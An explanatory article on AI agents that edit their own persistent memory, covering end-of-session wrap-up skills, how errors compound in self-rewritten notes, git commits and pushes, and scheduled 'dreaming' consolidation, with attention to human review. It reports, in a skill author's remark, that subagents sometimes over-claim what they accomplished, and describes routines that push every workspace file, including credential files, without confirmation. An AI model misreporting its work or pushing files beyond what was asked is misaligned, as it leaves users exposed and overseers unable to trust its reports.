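# AI systems that maintain their own memory: end-of-session routines, compounding errors and human review

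## What it means for an AI system to maintain its own memory

An AI system maintains its own memory when it writes, revises and deletes the notes that its later sessions will read. The underlying model stays the same as the notes change. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a study of such notes over time, describes these agents as fixed-weight models with "editable textual memory that they themselves maintain". An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run programs or search the web as well as produce text. The notes matter most for work that takes more than one session. Without them, a person working on a software project would have to explain the same conventions to the assistant each session.

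### Why a session starts blank

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights and ordinary use does not change them, so a model is the same after answering a million questions as it was before the first. Anything that distinguishes one conversation from another therefore has to be in the text that the model receives as input. That text and the model's reply must together fit within the context window, a maximum length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

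*Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens the context window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The page also explains why a chat feels continuous. At each turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far plus the newest message, so the model re-reads everything before it replies. That reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn.

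A session is one continuous stretch of work. When it ends, the software clears the context window, so the next session has nothing to re-read. In *Why Google AI's Jeff Dean and Hugging Face's CEO are backing a startup ...* (Buntz, 2025), Charles Packer, co-founder of the memory start-up Letta, gives the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy in one conversation, then asks for recipes in a new one that has no record of the allergy.

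Larger windows postpone this problem but don't remove it. The biggest Claude windows now hold a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. But a window of any size empties at the end of the session, and accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which Anthropic's documentation calls context rot.

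Software around the model keeps text in files or database entries on an ordinary disk, and copies some of it into the context window when a session starts or a search finds a match. The model then processes this text like any other input. The saved text is called persistent memory, and the files or entries that hold it form the memory store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, leaves the store's structure open: it may be a plain text buffer, a searchable database, a graph of linked facts or some mixture. People can open the store and read it, which is what matters for human review.

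### What persistent memory is not

Training also stores information, but in the model's weights. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines fine-tuning as further training of a model that has already gone through its main training. Hu and colleagues call the result parametric memory and distinguish it from memory stored outside the model in discrete units. A person who finds a false note in external memory can delete it, but the weights contain no separate entry to delete.

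Learning within one conversation is a separate case. If a user says that the project indents with tabs, the model will probably use tabs from then on, because the correction is in its context window. The correction is lost when the window is cleared, unless the software or the model has saved it first. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory within a task from memory across tasks, and they add that a single store can serve both, since the two differ in when the system writes and reads.

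Compaction is the easiest to confuse with persistent memory, because both involve a model summarising its own past. As a long conversation nears the limit of the window, the software replaces the earlier messages with a summary. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, calls this summary a "lossy boundary". The summary is part of the current session, whereas persistent memory remains available after the session ends. After a compaction, for example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so those instructions return word for word, but an instruction that the user only typed into the chat may be lost. Agents can also use the two mechanisms together. AAIF notes that OpenClaw, another agent, can prompt its model to save important information to memory files before a compaction, so that the summary is not the only surviving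 copy.

### Instructions from people, notes from the model

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of text that Claude Code carries over between sessions. The user writes CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes "auto memory", which consists of an index file named MEMORY.md and the topic files it points to.

| | CLAUDE.md | MEMORY.md and topic files |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The user or the user's organisation | Claude |
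| Typical content | Coding standards, build commands, "always do X" rules | The user's corrections and preferences, decisions, deadlines, where to find outside information |
| Reach | A project, a user or an organisation | One code repository on one machine |
| Loaded at the start | The whole file, up to 4 MiB | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md; topic files only on demand |

Anthropic added MEMORY.md to Claude Code in February 2026, according to *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026). Sawers quotes Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who told users to think of CLAUDE.md as their instructions to Claude and of MEMORY.md as a scratchpad that Claude updates. Claude does not add to MEMORY.md in every session. Its guidance is to save what could be useful in a future conversation and skip what it can work out from the code or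 find in CLAUDE.md.

The division between what users write and what Claude writes is looser than the table suggests. Users can edit or delete any memory file. Claude will add to CLAUDE.md on request, and one command has it inspect the code and draft the whole file. More important, Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and the memory files as context, not enforced configuration. A rule written by a manager and a guess saved by Claude both enter the context window as text, and the software doesn't force Claude to follow either.

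Claude Code limits the size of Claude's memory file, MEMORY.md. After Claude writes to the file, the software measures it, and near the limit it reminds Claude to shorten it by moving detail into topic files and by merging or dropping stale entries. Over the limit it returns an error, because the next session would not load the excess. Claude therefore eventually has to revise existing notes as well as add new ones. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts, the raw records of what a session's participants said and did, after a retention period, but it keeps the memory files. A note can thus remain after the only record against which anyone could check it is gone. Other designs retain more of a note's provenance, the record of where it came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted product for developers, mentions an audit log that identifies the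 agent and session behind each memory.

### Origins in 2023

Three research systems from 2023 established the pattern, and they differ in how much they let the model write.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write lessons from its own failures as an alternative to updating its weights. An actor model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third model, which may be the same language model under a different prompt, reads both and writes a short diagnosis. The software adds the diagnosis to memory and includes it in the context window for the next attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails a coding problem three times, records that it keeps forgetting to handle an empty input list, and checks for that case on its next try.

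Reflexion's memory usually held only one to three lessons, which the agent used in repeated attempts at the same task. The evaluator could be a crude rule. In a text-based household game, one version triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues listed the method's dependence on the model's self-evaluation, or on such rules of thumb, as a weakness, along with the lack of a formal guarantee of success. They expected better models to reduce this dependence.

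*Generative Agents* (2023) used a language model to run the inhabitants of a simulated village. Each character had a "memory stream", a list of timestamped observations such as "The refrigerator is empty." Since the whole list would not fit in the model's context window, the software scored every entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and gave the model the highest-scoring ones. The model itself rated each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the entry was created.

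The system's main novelty was reflection. Once the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the software gave the model its 100 latest records and prompted it for three high-level questions that they could answer. It then retrieved entries relevant to each question, prompted the model for general insights and the numbers of the entries that supported them, and stored the insights in the same stream with pointers to that evidence. Reflection was meant to help the model generalise from its observations. For example, Klaus, a simulated student, had to choose a companion for an hour. He chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often when he had only raw observations, but chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, when he also had reflections about that interest. Later reflections could draw on earlier ones, so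 the model was already generalising from its own generalisations, but the original observations stayed in the stream and could be traced through the pointers.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) went further by letting the model overwrite its memory. Context windows were small then, and GPT-4 had launched with 8,000 tokens, enough for about 140 chat messages by the paper's estimate. MemGPT's design borrowed from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. It treated the context window as fast memory and an external database as the disk. One block of the window, the "working context", held key facts about the user and the agent's persona, and the model could edit that block through function calls. When the window was about 70% full, the software inserted a warning so that the model could save what mattered. When it was full, the software evicted perhaps half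 of the messages and updated a running summary to cover them. The evicted messages stayed in the database, where the model could search for them.

Packer and colleagues describe the editing and searching as "entirely self-directed", with no user involved. The working context had a fixed size, which limited what it could hold, and the model could replace a stored fact with a newer version. Reflexion had only added lessons and let old ones drop off, and *Generative Agents* had only added insights to the stream.

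### The update loop

Most later designs fit one formula:

> new memory = update(old memory, new transcript)

Hu and colleagues divide a memory update into two stages. In formation, the system extracts candidate notes from what has just happened. In evolution, it integrates these into the existing store and may combine duplicates, resolve conflicts or discard entries of little use. Retrieval, a separate step, selects which entries the model receives when it next acts. Some systems update their memory after every exchange and others only when a task or session ends.

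A system can update its memory in four ways. Suppose a store contains the note "Releases go out on Fridays", and in today's session the user mentions that the team has moved them to Thursdays. The system can add a second note with today's date and leave the first alone, which is the only operation an append-only store permits. It can change the day in the first note, which is an in-place rewrite and erases the old wording unless the system keeps a copy. It can merge the new fact with existing notes on the release checklist and the holiday freeze into one entry on releases. Or it can delete the Friday note.

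*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the same four choices, though the names vary between systems. Mem0, a memory layer for agents, has commands to add, update, delete and do nothing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses add, update, delete and retrieve, so a merge takes an update and some deletions.

An append-only store never loses wording, and storage is cheap, but problems arise when the system reads its notes back. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, lists noise, privacy risk and worse retrieval as the results of unconstrained accumulation. An assistant that finds both the Thursday and the Friday note must work out which still applies, and after a year of sessions it may face hundreds of such pairs. Tidying is therefore useful, but every operation other than adding can destroy information.

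Systems also differ in how much of the update they leave to the model. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) distinguishes designs in which developers prompt a model to merge entries or resolve conflicts, sometimes under strict written procedures, from designs such as MemGPT, in which the agent chooses the operation. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's merged notes before accepting them. The software answers a query from retrieved notes, adds the exchange to the store, and from time to time has a model draft merged versions of related notes. A draft replaces the originals only if it clears two scoring thresholds and is short enough relative to the notes it would replace.

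All of these designs have a property that the formula hides, because the transcript is not independent of the memory. The notes were in the window while the model worked, so they helped to produce the record that will now revise them:

> new memory = update(old memory, session(old memory, new task))

Old memory enters an update twice, first as the text being revised and again through its effect on the session transcripts. For example, an agent might see a payment test fail at random and save the note "Failures in the payment tests are noise; ignore them." In later sessions it reads the note and ignores the failures. Those transcripts then contain no investigation of a payment failure, so an update step that checks them for contradictions will find none. It may even find several sessions in which ignoring the tests seemed to do no harm. Good notes also shape later transcripts. "Start the database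 before running the tests" spares the agent a detour in the next session, so it gets far enough to learn something new.

Lam and colleagues contrast this with a model that looks things up in a fixed library of documents, where a bad lookup spoils one answer. They argue that errors persist and accumulate in a store that the agent rewrites. But the same loop would compound useful notes as readily as false ones, so its structure alone cannot settle whether the store gets better or worse. Much depends on whether something outside the loop reveals errors, such as a failing program, a grader or a user who objects.

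The first question is whether self-maintained notes get better or worse with use. To test this, an experimenter needs a no-memory baseline, which is the same model's score on the same tasks without any notes. The experimenter also has to look for drift, the gradual departure of the notes from what the transcripts support. The second question is which changes a person should still check. Users who read every edit have taken the bookkeeping back from the assistant. If they read none, they rely on the same model to write the notes and to catch the errors in them.

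## Wrap-up routines at the end of a session

A wrap-up routine is a fixed set of steps an AI system follows to update its memory store when a session ends. Users of Claude Code and OpenClaw have published many such routines, mostly as skills, which are text files of instructions in ordinary English, often with a few commands. The agent loads a skill when the user asks for it or when the conversation matches its description. According to Anthropic, the file's header in Claude Code controls whether the user or Claude may start the skill.

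These files are good evidence of what their designers intend, and they are specific enough to show where a note could go wrong. They cannot show whether a model follows the steps or whether the notes improve the next session, because that would take records of real sessions and a baseline without memory.

Suppose a developer is working on a train and has the assistant run a project's tests. The upload test fails because the server takes longer than the permitted 5 seconds to answer. The developer mentions the slow connection, the assistant raises the limit to 30 seconds, and the test passes. At the end of the session the assistant saves the note "Always use the longer timeout," which omits the slow connection mentioned in the transcript. On the office network this is bad advice, since an upload that takes 20 seconds there probably has a fault that the 5-second limit would have caught.

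Seven routines cover most of the choices designers make. Playbooks' *session-wrap-up skill* is a short routine for OpenClaw by branexp. SkillsMP's *wrap*, by mtschoen, is much longer and gives the user a say at almost every stage. In SkillsMP's *Wrap-Up*, whose examples come from data analysis, Claude works silently. *Session Wrap-Up* is a four-phase checklist in which Claude applies every change without asking, while skills.sh's *dev-wrapup* forbids any change the user has not confirmed. Open Skill Index's *Session-orchestrator session-end* belongs to a larger system that divides coding work among several agents. The user starts it with the command /close, according to ClaudSkills' *Session End Skill*. OpenCnid's *upsum* keeps a full record of the project alongside a short summary.

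| Routine | Starts when | Approval of notes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw session-wrap-up | The user says "wrap up" or types the command | None | Commits every changed file and pushes |
| mtschoen's wrap | The user explicitly asks | In batches, before writing | Commits its own edits; pushes only if the user chooses to |
| Silent Wrap-Up | The user gives any sign of finishing | None | Commits the session's files; no push |
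| Four-phase Session Wrap-Up | The user says "wrap up", "close session" or similar | None; summary afterwards | Commits |
| dev-wrapup | The user runs it | Item by item, before writing | No commit step |
| session-orchestrator | The user types /close | Only for rule files | Commits the session's files and pushes |
| upsum | The user types /upsum | None mentioned | Lists uncommitted and unpushed work |

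### Starting the routine

upsum blocks Claude from starting the routine, even when the user asks it to, so the user has to type the command. According to the README, a routine that started by itself would run on every throwaway session. The drawback is that people forget to type the command, which the README calls the routine's "real soft spot". mtschoen takes a similar view in wrap, reasoning that people often quit a session just to restart the program or reboot the machine. A separate reminder may prompt the user at the end of a session, and a small script lists recent sessions that ended without a wrap-up.

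Other designers would rather catch every ending. The triggers for the silent routine include "let's call it", "that's it for today" and any other sign that the user is finishing. codewithmukesh's *wrap-up-ritual* adds "that's all for now". People also say such things about a single bug or file. If Claude misreads them while using the silent routine, it edits the project's documentation and makes a commit while the user thinks the conversation is still going.

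mtschoen's wrap has one more step before anything else happens. Claude looks back through the conversation for requests that it never finished, and the user decides whether to finish them first, hand them on in a note or drop them.

### Scanning the conversation

Next, the model reviews the session while most of it is still in the context window. skills.sh's *wrap-up-session* (2026) warns against delegating this to a subagent, a second copy of the model with its own context window, because the subagent has not seen the conversation. In mtschoen's wrap, subagents inspect old plans and stray files, but the main model drafts the memories. After a compaction, Claude goes back to the transcript on disk. In the timeout example, the developer may have mentioned the train two hours before the end, and a summary could easily keep the fix but omit the remark.

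The designers differ in what they tell the model to look for. branexp's list for the OpenClaw routine has topics, decisions, lessons, problems and their solutions, and "commands, configs, or code that worked", which would include a 30-second timeout that worked. dev-wrapup puts more weight on what went badly, with categories for the user's corrections, the assistant's mistakes and knowledge gaps, and steps the user had to repeat.

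Most of the files also include rules to stop the model from saving too much. The silent routine has the rule "An empty update is better than a noisy one." mtschoen makes Claude go through every category on a checklist, even those that seem empty, but counts it as a failure if Claude invents an item to fill one. Under dev-wrapup, a finding counts only if it would change the assistant's behaviour in a future session, which excludes temporary debugging notes and anything an experienced developer would already know.

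Anthropic publishes its own closing routine, the command /revise-claude-md, as part of a plugin. Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md Management* lists the plugin with 287,247 installs, which measure demand, not usefulness. The command instructs Claude to leave out "one-off fixes unlikely to recur", according to the copy monkey1sai put in a public repository, *claude-command-claude-md-management-revise-claude-md*. Claude would probably save nothing about the train journey under this rule, which would be fine. But Claude has seen only one session and can't tell whether the developer takes that train once a year or every morning.

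### Wording the note

A model is most likely to lose the conditions under which a finding applies when it writes the finding down as a line of text. The *wrap-up* routine from skills.sh prescribes the format "[LEARN] Category: Rule", which has no place to state when the rule applies. A model that fills it in will produce something like "[LEARN] Testing: Always use the longer timeout".

Anthropic's command has a subtler version of the problem. It tells Claude to write one line per concept, with a command or pattern followed by a brief description, because CLAUDE.md takes up space in every session. Claude shows the developer a one-line reason above each proposed line, but in monkey1sai's copy that reason is outside the block of text that goes into the file. The developer might read "Why: the upload test timed out on a slow network", agree, and approve a rule that doesn't mention the network.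 The next session would then load the rule without that condition.

A one-line rule can still include its condition, as in "On slow networks, give the upload test 30 seconds". A template with a field for the condition would prompt the model to write it, and so would a log that records the event as well as the lesson. The OpenClaw routine includes such a log. Before editing MEMORY.md, the model writes a dated file with the problems solved and "how they were solved", and a reasonable entry there would mention the train. MEMORY.md might still contain the rule without its condition, but a person or a later session could look up the date and find out where the rule came from.

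### Choosing a file

The file a note is saved in determines who will read it and how often. *Session Wrap-Up* gives Claude four main destinations. Permanent project conventions go into CLAUDE.md, instructions about certain types of file go into a rules folder, Claude's own insights go into auto memory, and private or short-lived matters go into CLAUDE.local.md. Anthropic explains that a team shares its CLAUDE.md through version control, while CLAUDE.local.md stays on one person's machine, and that a rule with a file path attached loads only when Claude works with matching files.

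A few designers give the routine a wider scope. The *wrap* skill from skills.sh (2026) has the agent update its other skills with bug fixes and new patterns from the session, so the model also revises the procedures it will follow later.

dev-wrapup sends most findings to the shared files. If Claude can phrase a finding as an instruction, it does not count as personal memory. If more than half of the findings are heading for personal memory, Claude has to reconsider them. Two of the file's own examples show how this works. "Tests must run with --no-cache flag" goes to the whole team, while a flaky test "caused by timezone mismatch" remains a private observation.

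Under these rules, who sees the note about the timeout depends on how it is worded. "The upload test timed out on a train" is an observation and would stay in one person's notes, while "Always use the longer timeout" is an instruction and would go into CLAUDE.md, and from there to every colleague. Dropping the condition therefore makes the note less accurate and also spreads it to more people.

### Asking first or applying everything

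dev-wrapup comes closest to full review. Claude explains each finding in two or three sentences, lists them all in a table and waits for the user to reply with numbers, "all" or "none". For each item that goes into a file, Claude then shows the exact change and waits again. The developer from the train would have two chances to object to the word "always".

The routine also keeps a log of these decisions. For each finding it records the type, the proposed file and whether the user accepted it, skipped it or sent it elsewhere. If the user has skipped a type at least 70% of the time, Claude stops proposing it unless a new case is unusually specific. After 30 sessions the routine condenses the older records into statistics and keeps the latest 20 in full. The user's choices give the loop its only judgement from outside the model, but that judgement is noisy. If a user answers "none" because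 it is late, the log treats every finding as rejected on its merits, and after enough such sessions Claude will stop showing whole categories of finding.

*Session Wrap-Up* has Claude apply and commit its changes without asking first, then list them afterwards. Claude also renames and moves misplaced files and runs the project's deployment script if there is one. It waits for the user's approval only before publishing a blog or forum post about the session. SharedContext's *claude-md-management*, a third-party version of Anthropic's command, normally asks for approval, but its "--auto" option skips the question so that the command can run unattended.

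mtschoen's wrap falls between these and groups the decisions. Claude presents each batch with evidence, a recommendation, a level of confidence and the exact action that approval would trigger. If a phase turns up nothing, Claude doesn't ask the user anything. In a *wrap-up* on skills.sh that derives from another developer's workflow, Claude instead runs all its checks and reports the results before writing anything, and the user can stop it at that point.

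### Adding, rewriting and pruning

In the silent routine, Claude reads CLAUDE.md and adds what is new without changing the existing text. This protects good notes from careless edits, but it also leaves bad ones in place. If the developer later explains that the long timeout is only for trains, Claude adds a second line without removing the first. Anthropic warns that when two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

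codewithmukesh's routine replaces text instead. Each session overwrites a single handoff file, on the principle that "Old handoffs are not valuable; current state is", as skills.sh's *wrap-up-ritual* (2026) puts it. Anything worth learning goes into MEMORY.md as a permanent rule. That is a sensible way to track unfinished work, but it is hard on the timeout. The story of the train would be in the handoff file, which lasts until the next session ends, and the rule would be in MEMORY.md, which has no such limit.

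upsum combines the two operations. Its record gains one entry per session and nobody ever edits it. Its summary has a fixed word budget, and the model rewrites it whole each time. Recent sessions keep nearly all their detail in the summary, while older ones shrink, eventually to a label of a word or two. An entry about the timeout would at first include the slow network. Months later the summary might say only "test timeouts", but the full entry would still be in the record. Of the seven routines, this one has the most explicit protection for the condition, provided that the model wrote it down on the first day.

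In upsum, a mistake in one summary can persist if the model writes the next one mainly from that summary, which is shorter and easier to edit than the record. Deriving every summary from the record can prevent this, but the record keeps growing, so reading all of it before each rewrite becomes slower and eventually impossible within one context window.

Pruning goes further and removes notes. Anthropic recommends keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines and says that Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Under ClaudSkills' *Wrapup*, Claude ends a session by pruning stale content from any section of the file except the one on resources. mtschoen's wrap has more safeguards. Before Claude deletes a plan or scratch file, it must search the file for loose ends, such as "we should fix X later", and save them elsewhere. It deletes nothing in a project where saving the memories failed. Files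 that are not yet in the version history need individual approval, which makes sense because no earlier copy exists. Claude Code Guide's *Session End and Defrag Workflow* leaves heavier tidying to a separate monthly routine.

### Checking notes against the project

Session-orchestrator checks the session's work before it commits anything. Claude goes through the plan from the start of the session and looks for evidence that each item is complete, for example in the changed files or a test run. A reviewing agent examines the changes, and Claude runs a list of quality checks. Users can also switch on a check of the notes.

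ClaudSkills' *CLAUDE.md Drift-Check Skill* describes a check run by an ordinary program, not a model. The program scans CLAUDE.md and some related files to test whether file paths exist, whether the stated number of projects matches the number of project folders, whether session files mentioned in the notes still exist, and whether tasks listed as upcoming are already closed. The last test skips sections about past work, where a closed task is not an error. By default the program only warns, but a stricter setting stops the session from closing.

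"Drift" in that skill's name means that the notes no longer match the project's files. This is narrower than departure from what the transcripts support, but it has the advantage that a program can measure it without relying on the model that wrote the notes. Most lessons, such as "Always use the longer timeout", contain no path, number or task reference, so the program has nothing to test and passes them. A program could check that the timeout is currently 30 seconds but couldn't judge whether 30 seconds is the right setting.

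### Committing

Most routines save their work with git, the standard tool for keeping a version history of files. The user or agent stages, or selects, some of the changed files and then commits them, which stores a snapshot with a date and a message. Anyone with the repository can then compare versions, restore an old wording or reverse a whole commit. This protects self-maintained notes, because the old wording is still available after an in-place rewrite if somebody committed the file beforehand.

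How useful the history is depends on what each commit contains. The OpenClaw routine stages everything in the workspace and makes one commit with a message such as "wrap-up: 2026-01-30 session summary". This puts notes and program code in the same commit, so a user who wants to remove a bad note has to pick out the file by hand, because reverting the whole commit would also undo the day's programming. mtschoen's wrap avoids this by making two commits. The first contains only the routine's own edits and is tagged with the session's identifier. The second contains the user's work, for which Claude must offer five options, from pushing it to leaving it alone.

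The silent routine instead has Claude compare the list of changed files with its record of the files it wrote during the session, stage its own files by name and ask the user about the rest. This seems to conflict with the file's opening instruction to ask no questions. A model could reasonably follow either instruction, and a reader can't predict from the text which one it will follow.

Git covers only the files inside a repository, and Claude Code keeps auto memory in a folder in the user's home directory, so a commit in the project saves CLAUDE.md but not MEMORY.md. It also omits CLAUDE.local.md, which users normally exclude on purpose. OpenClaw's memory files are in the workspace, so branexp's commit includes them. Git also can't restore information that nobody wrote down. The developer can delete the timeout rule in seconds, but if no version of any file mentions the slow network, there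 is no earlier wording to restore. Someone also has to notice that the rule is wrong, which git doesn't help with.

### Pushing to a server

A push copies commits from the user's machine to a remote server, often one that colleagues or the public can read. A good reason to push at the end of every session is that work that exists on one laptop is easy to lose. session-orchestrator makes pushing mandatory for that reason, but it also requires Claude to stage files one at a time, review the changes and ask the user about any that Claude didn't make. The OpenClaw routine runs `git add -A`, which stages every change in the workspace, and the push that follows is "automatic (no confirmation prompt)".

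That combination drew a warning from ClawHub, the registry where OpenClaw users find skills. The registry uses ClawScan, which OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes as a tool that runs several security scanners on a skill and passes their results to a judge. The report of 10 May 2026 in ClawHub's *Session Wrap-Up* (2026) made three findings:

- The agent could publish unrelated, unfinished or sensitive files when the user had only asked to wrap up.
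- The push uses the user's own git credentials, with no limit on which repository or branch it affects.
- Private details from the conversation may persist in the memory files and influence later sessions.

A later version of the report, ClawHub's *Session Wrap-Up*, rated these as high, medium and low risks respectively. ClawHub recommended staging only the notes, showing the user the changes and asking before pushing.

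For example, the developer might export a list of customers in the morning to test an import function and leave the file in the workspace. When the developer says "wrap up" that evening, the agent writes its notes and stages everything, including the customer list unless a settings file excludes it. The routine prints the names of the staged files but doesn't pause for anyone to read them, and seconds later the list is on the server. Deleting the file the next day removes it only from the current version. The earlier commit still contains it, because git keeps the history that makes old notes recoverable.

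ClawScan reads a skill's files without running them, so the report identifies a risk, not an actual leak. All 66 antivirus vendors on VirusTotal, a service that pools malware scanners, called the same skill clean, because antivirus programs look for malicious code and this skill has none. VirusTotal gave it a "Pass" in its own review of 12 May, on ClawHub's *Session Wrap-Up* page (2026), but warned that it could expose sensitive data. ClawHub's listing marked it "Suspicious". The danger comes from a step that does what its description says in a workspace that contains something private.

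Other routines share the OpenClaw routine's problem. ClawHub's *Alex Session Wrap-Up* (2026) reports on a script that specifically stages and pushes files ending in ".env", where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. The script also sends recent memory entries to an outside model provider and appends the reply to the memory file. Another routine, on skills.sh, stages everything and pushes to the main branch. Two hosting services automatically deploy the software from that branch, so closing a session can change the live product. By contrast, ClawHub's *Close Loop* (2026) reports that the scanner judged a comparable routine benign, though that routine may also move and commit files.

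An automatic push of the timeout note gives colleagues the rule the next time they update their copy of the project. They weren't on the train, and they can't learn about it from the line.

A user can guard against this without relying on the skill's wording. Claude Code supports hooks, small programs that run at set moments. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that runs before Claude uses a tool can block a command or force a confirmation prompt. A hook on `git push` can therefore make Claude Code ask the user for confirmation even if the skill instructs Claude to skip that step. mtschoen's rule "Never push without the explicit (p)ush choice" is better policy than branexp's automatic push, but it is also only an instruction to the model and can't block a command by itself.

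### Reporting to the user

The designs differ most in the last step, reporting to the user. Under the silent routine, Claude replies only with a fixed message, "Wrap-up complete. See you in the next life," and records even a failed commit only in the session log. mtschoen's wrap ends with a list of what Claude saved, what the user rejected and what remains unfinished, even if the user cancels halfway.

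mtschoen also has the main model compare the subagents' reports with the version history and the files on disk, because subagents "occasionally over-claim what they accomplished". This is an author's remark and not a measurement, but it is one of the few places where a skill file records how models actually behave. It suggests that a report of a finished step is weak evidence that the step took place.

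Even an accurate report can leave out important wording. The sample output of the OpenClaw routine includes the line "MEMORY.md: Added memory system learnings", which gives the file and the topic but not the text that was added. After the train journey, the equivalent line would be "MEMORY.md: Added testing learnings", and the developer would have to open the file to find the word "always".

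## Scheduled consolidation between sessions

A wrap-up routine normally processes one session, often while someone waits for it to finish. Developers have also built maintenance jobs that run between sessions and read the transcripts of many sessions together. These jobs can compare what happened on different days, and they can spend longer on each note because nobody is waiting for them.

### Using idle time

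Most assistants do all their reasoning after a question arrives, even when they have had the relevant material for hours. A coding assistant, for example, may have a user's program files overnight. If the user asks ten questions about those files in the morning, the model may work out the same facts ten times. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell et al., 2025) proposes doing some of this work before the questions arrive. The team was from Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, and several members had also written the MemGPT paper.

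In the usual arrangement, the model receives a question q together with its context c and spends a reasoning budget B to reach an answer a:

> T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model rewrites the context while it would otherwise be idle, before it has the question. It later answers from the rewritten context c′ with a much smaller budget b:

> S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

One test problem, from a US mathematics competition, describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model is later asked for how many stack sizes up to 2,024 Bob can force a win if Alice starts. It can work out in advance that Bob wins whenever the size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, so it only has to count those sizes once the question arrives.

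On mathematics problems split in this way, most models needed about a fifth of the usual computing after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The idle work also uses computing, so the total saving depends on how many questions share a context. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that text generated while a user waits costs ten times as much as text generated in idle time. The method compared less well when few questions shared a context.

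The advance work also helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. When the models had a large budget at answer time, it could hurt slightly, perhaps because it filled the context window with irrelevant material. Lin and colleagues found something similar in a trial on software changes that affected at least three files. Advance exploration helped at low budgets, but at high budgets the agents without it chose which files to edit more precisely.

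Consolidation relies on a similar guess, because a job that decides which notes to keep has to predict what later sessions will need. The paper's prompts also show how a guess can become a stored fact. They instruct the idle model to draw every conclusion and "potential hypotheses" it can and, where it is uncertain, to replace old facts with the most likely new ones. The prompts for short answers then instruct the answering model not to recompute anything already in the notes, while the prompt for the longest answers instructs it to check the notes first. This matters little in a competition problem, where the context is complete and never changes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real use involves many rounds and that the context changes between them, but their experiments don't test a memory store that a model rewrites month after month.

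### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic applied the idea to memory stores in May 2026, when it launched "dreaming" for Managed Agents, its hosted product for developers. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and refines what the agents have saved. The agents still write notes as they work. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams*, those notes are "local and incremental", so a store collects duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions.

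A dream runs as follows:

1. The developer selects a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a Claude model to do the work. The developer can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes.
2. The software copies the memory store. Everything that follows happens in the copy, and the original stays as it was.
3. Claude reads the notes and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. This takes from minutes to a few hours, depending mainly on the number of transcripts.
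4. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions, in place of the old one or alongside it, or else deletes or archives it.

The instructions influence what Claude reads closely, what it merges or drops, and how it arranges the result. But Anthropic warns that an instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect, so a developer who wants to fix a single note has to edit the new store directly.

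If a dream fails or the developer cancels it, it leaves behind a partly written store, so software that attaches new stores automatically needs to check that the dream finished. The dream also runs as its own session, so the developer can watch what Claude reads and writes and can still see the transcript afterwards. This provides some record of where the edits came from, which few of the wrap-up routines offer.

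At the launch, Anthropic said that dreaming could update memory automatically or let developers review the changes first. In the documented interface, every dream produces a separate store, so automatic updating presumably means that the developer's own software attaches the new store without anyone reading it. Course notes by AI Learning describe a view in Anthropic's console that shows developers what changed.

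Keeping the original store makes a bad dream easy to reverse until agents start adding notes to the new one. After that, going back means losing those notes or copying them across. A smaller problem is that any notes agents add to the original during the hours a dream takes will probably be missing from the new store.

In November 2026 Anthropic still listed Dreaming as a research preview, with default limits on how often a developer can start a dream. Anthropic's documented maximum is 100 sessions per dream, although AI Learning's notes suggest that one dream can process hundreds. Because the feature depends on stored transcripts, customers whose agreements with Anthropic rule out data retention can't use it unless they host the agents themselves.

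### Auto-dream in Claude Code

The equivalent for Claude Code is much less documented. Sawers, writing for Tessl, reported that Anthropic was testing "auto dream", a feature that periodically reviews and rewrites what Claude remembers. *How Claude Dreams*, a post on a personal blog, describes two components inside the program. One runs at the end of each conversational turn, looks only at recent messages and decides whether any are worth saving. The other starts a background subagent that goes through transcripts of past sessions, merges and corrects the existing notes, and writes the result back to disk. A user would notice the subagent only in the list of background tasks.

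Anthropic's public documentation doesn't confirm any of this. In November 2026, its list of Claude Code commands didn't include `/dream`, and its page on memory didn't mention auto-dream. The blog's account may describe a test that reached only some users, or a version that Anthropic has since changed.

Third parties have written their own versions. SkillsMP's *Dream* skill contains instructions for Claude to find both the memory folder and the saved transcripts. The user can choose a full pass in four phases or a lighter one that only removes stale and duplicate notes. One of its triggers is "at the end of a productive session", so a user can run cross-session consolidation as a long wrap-up.

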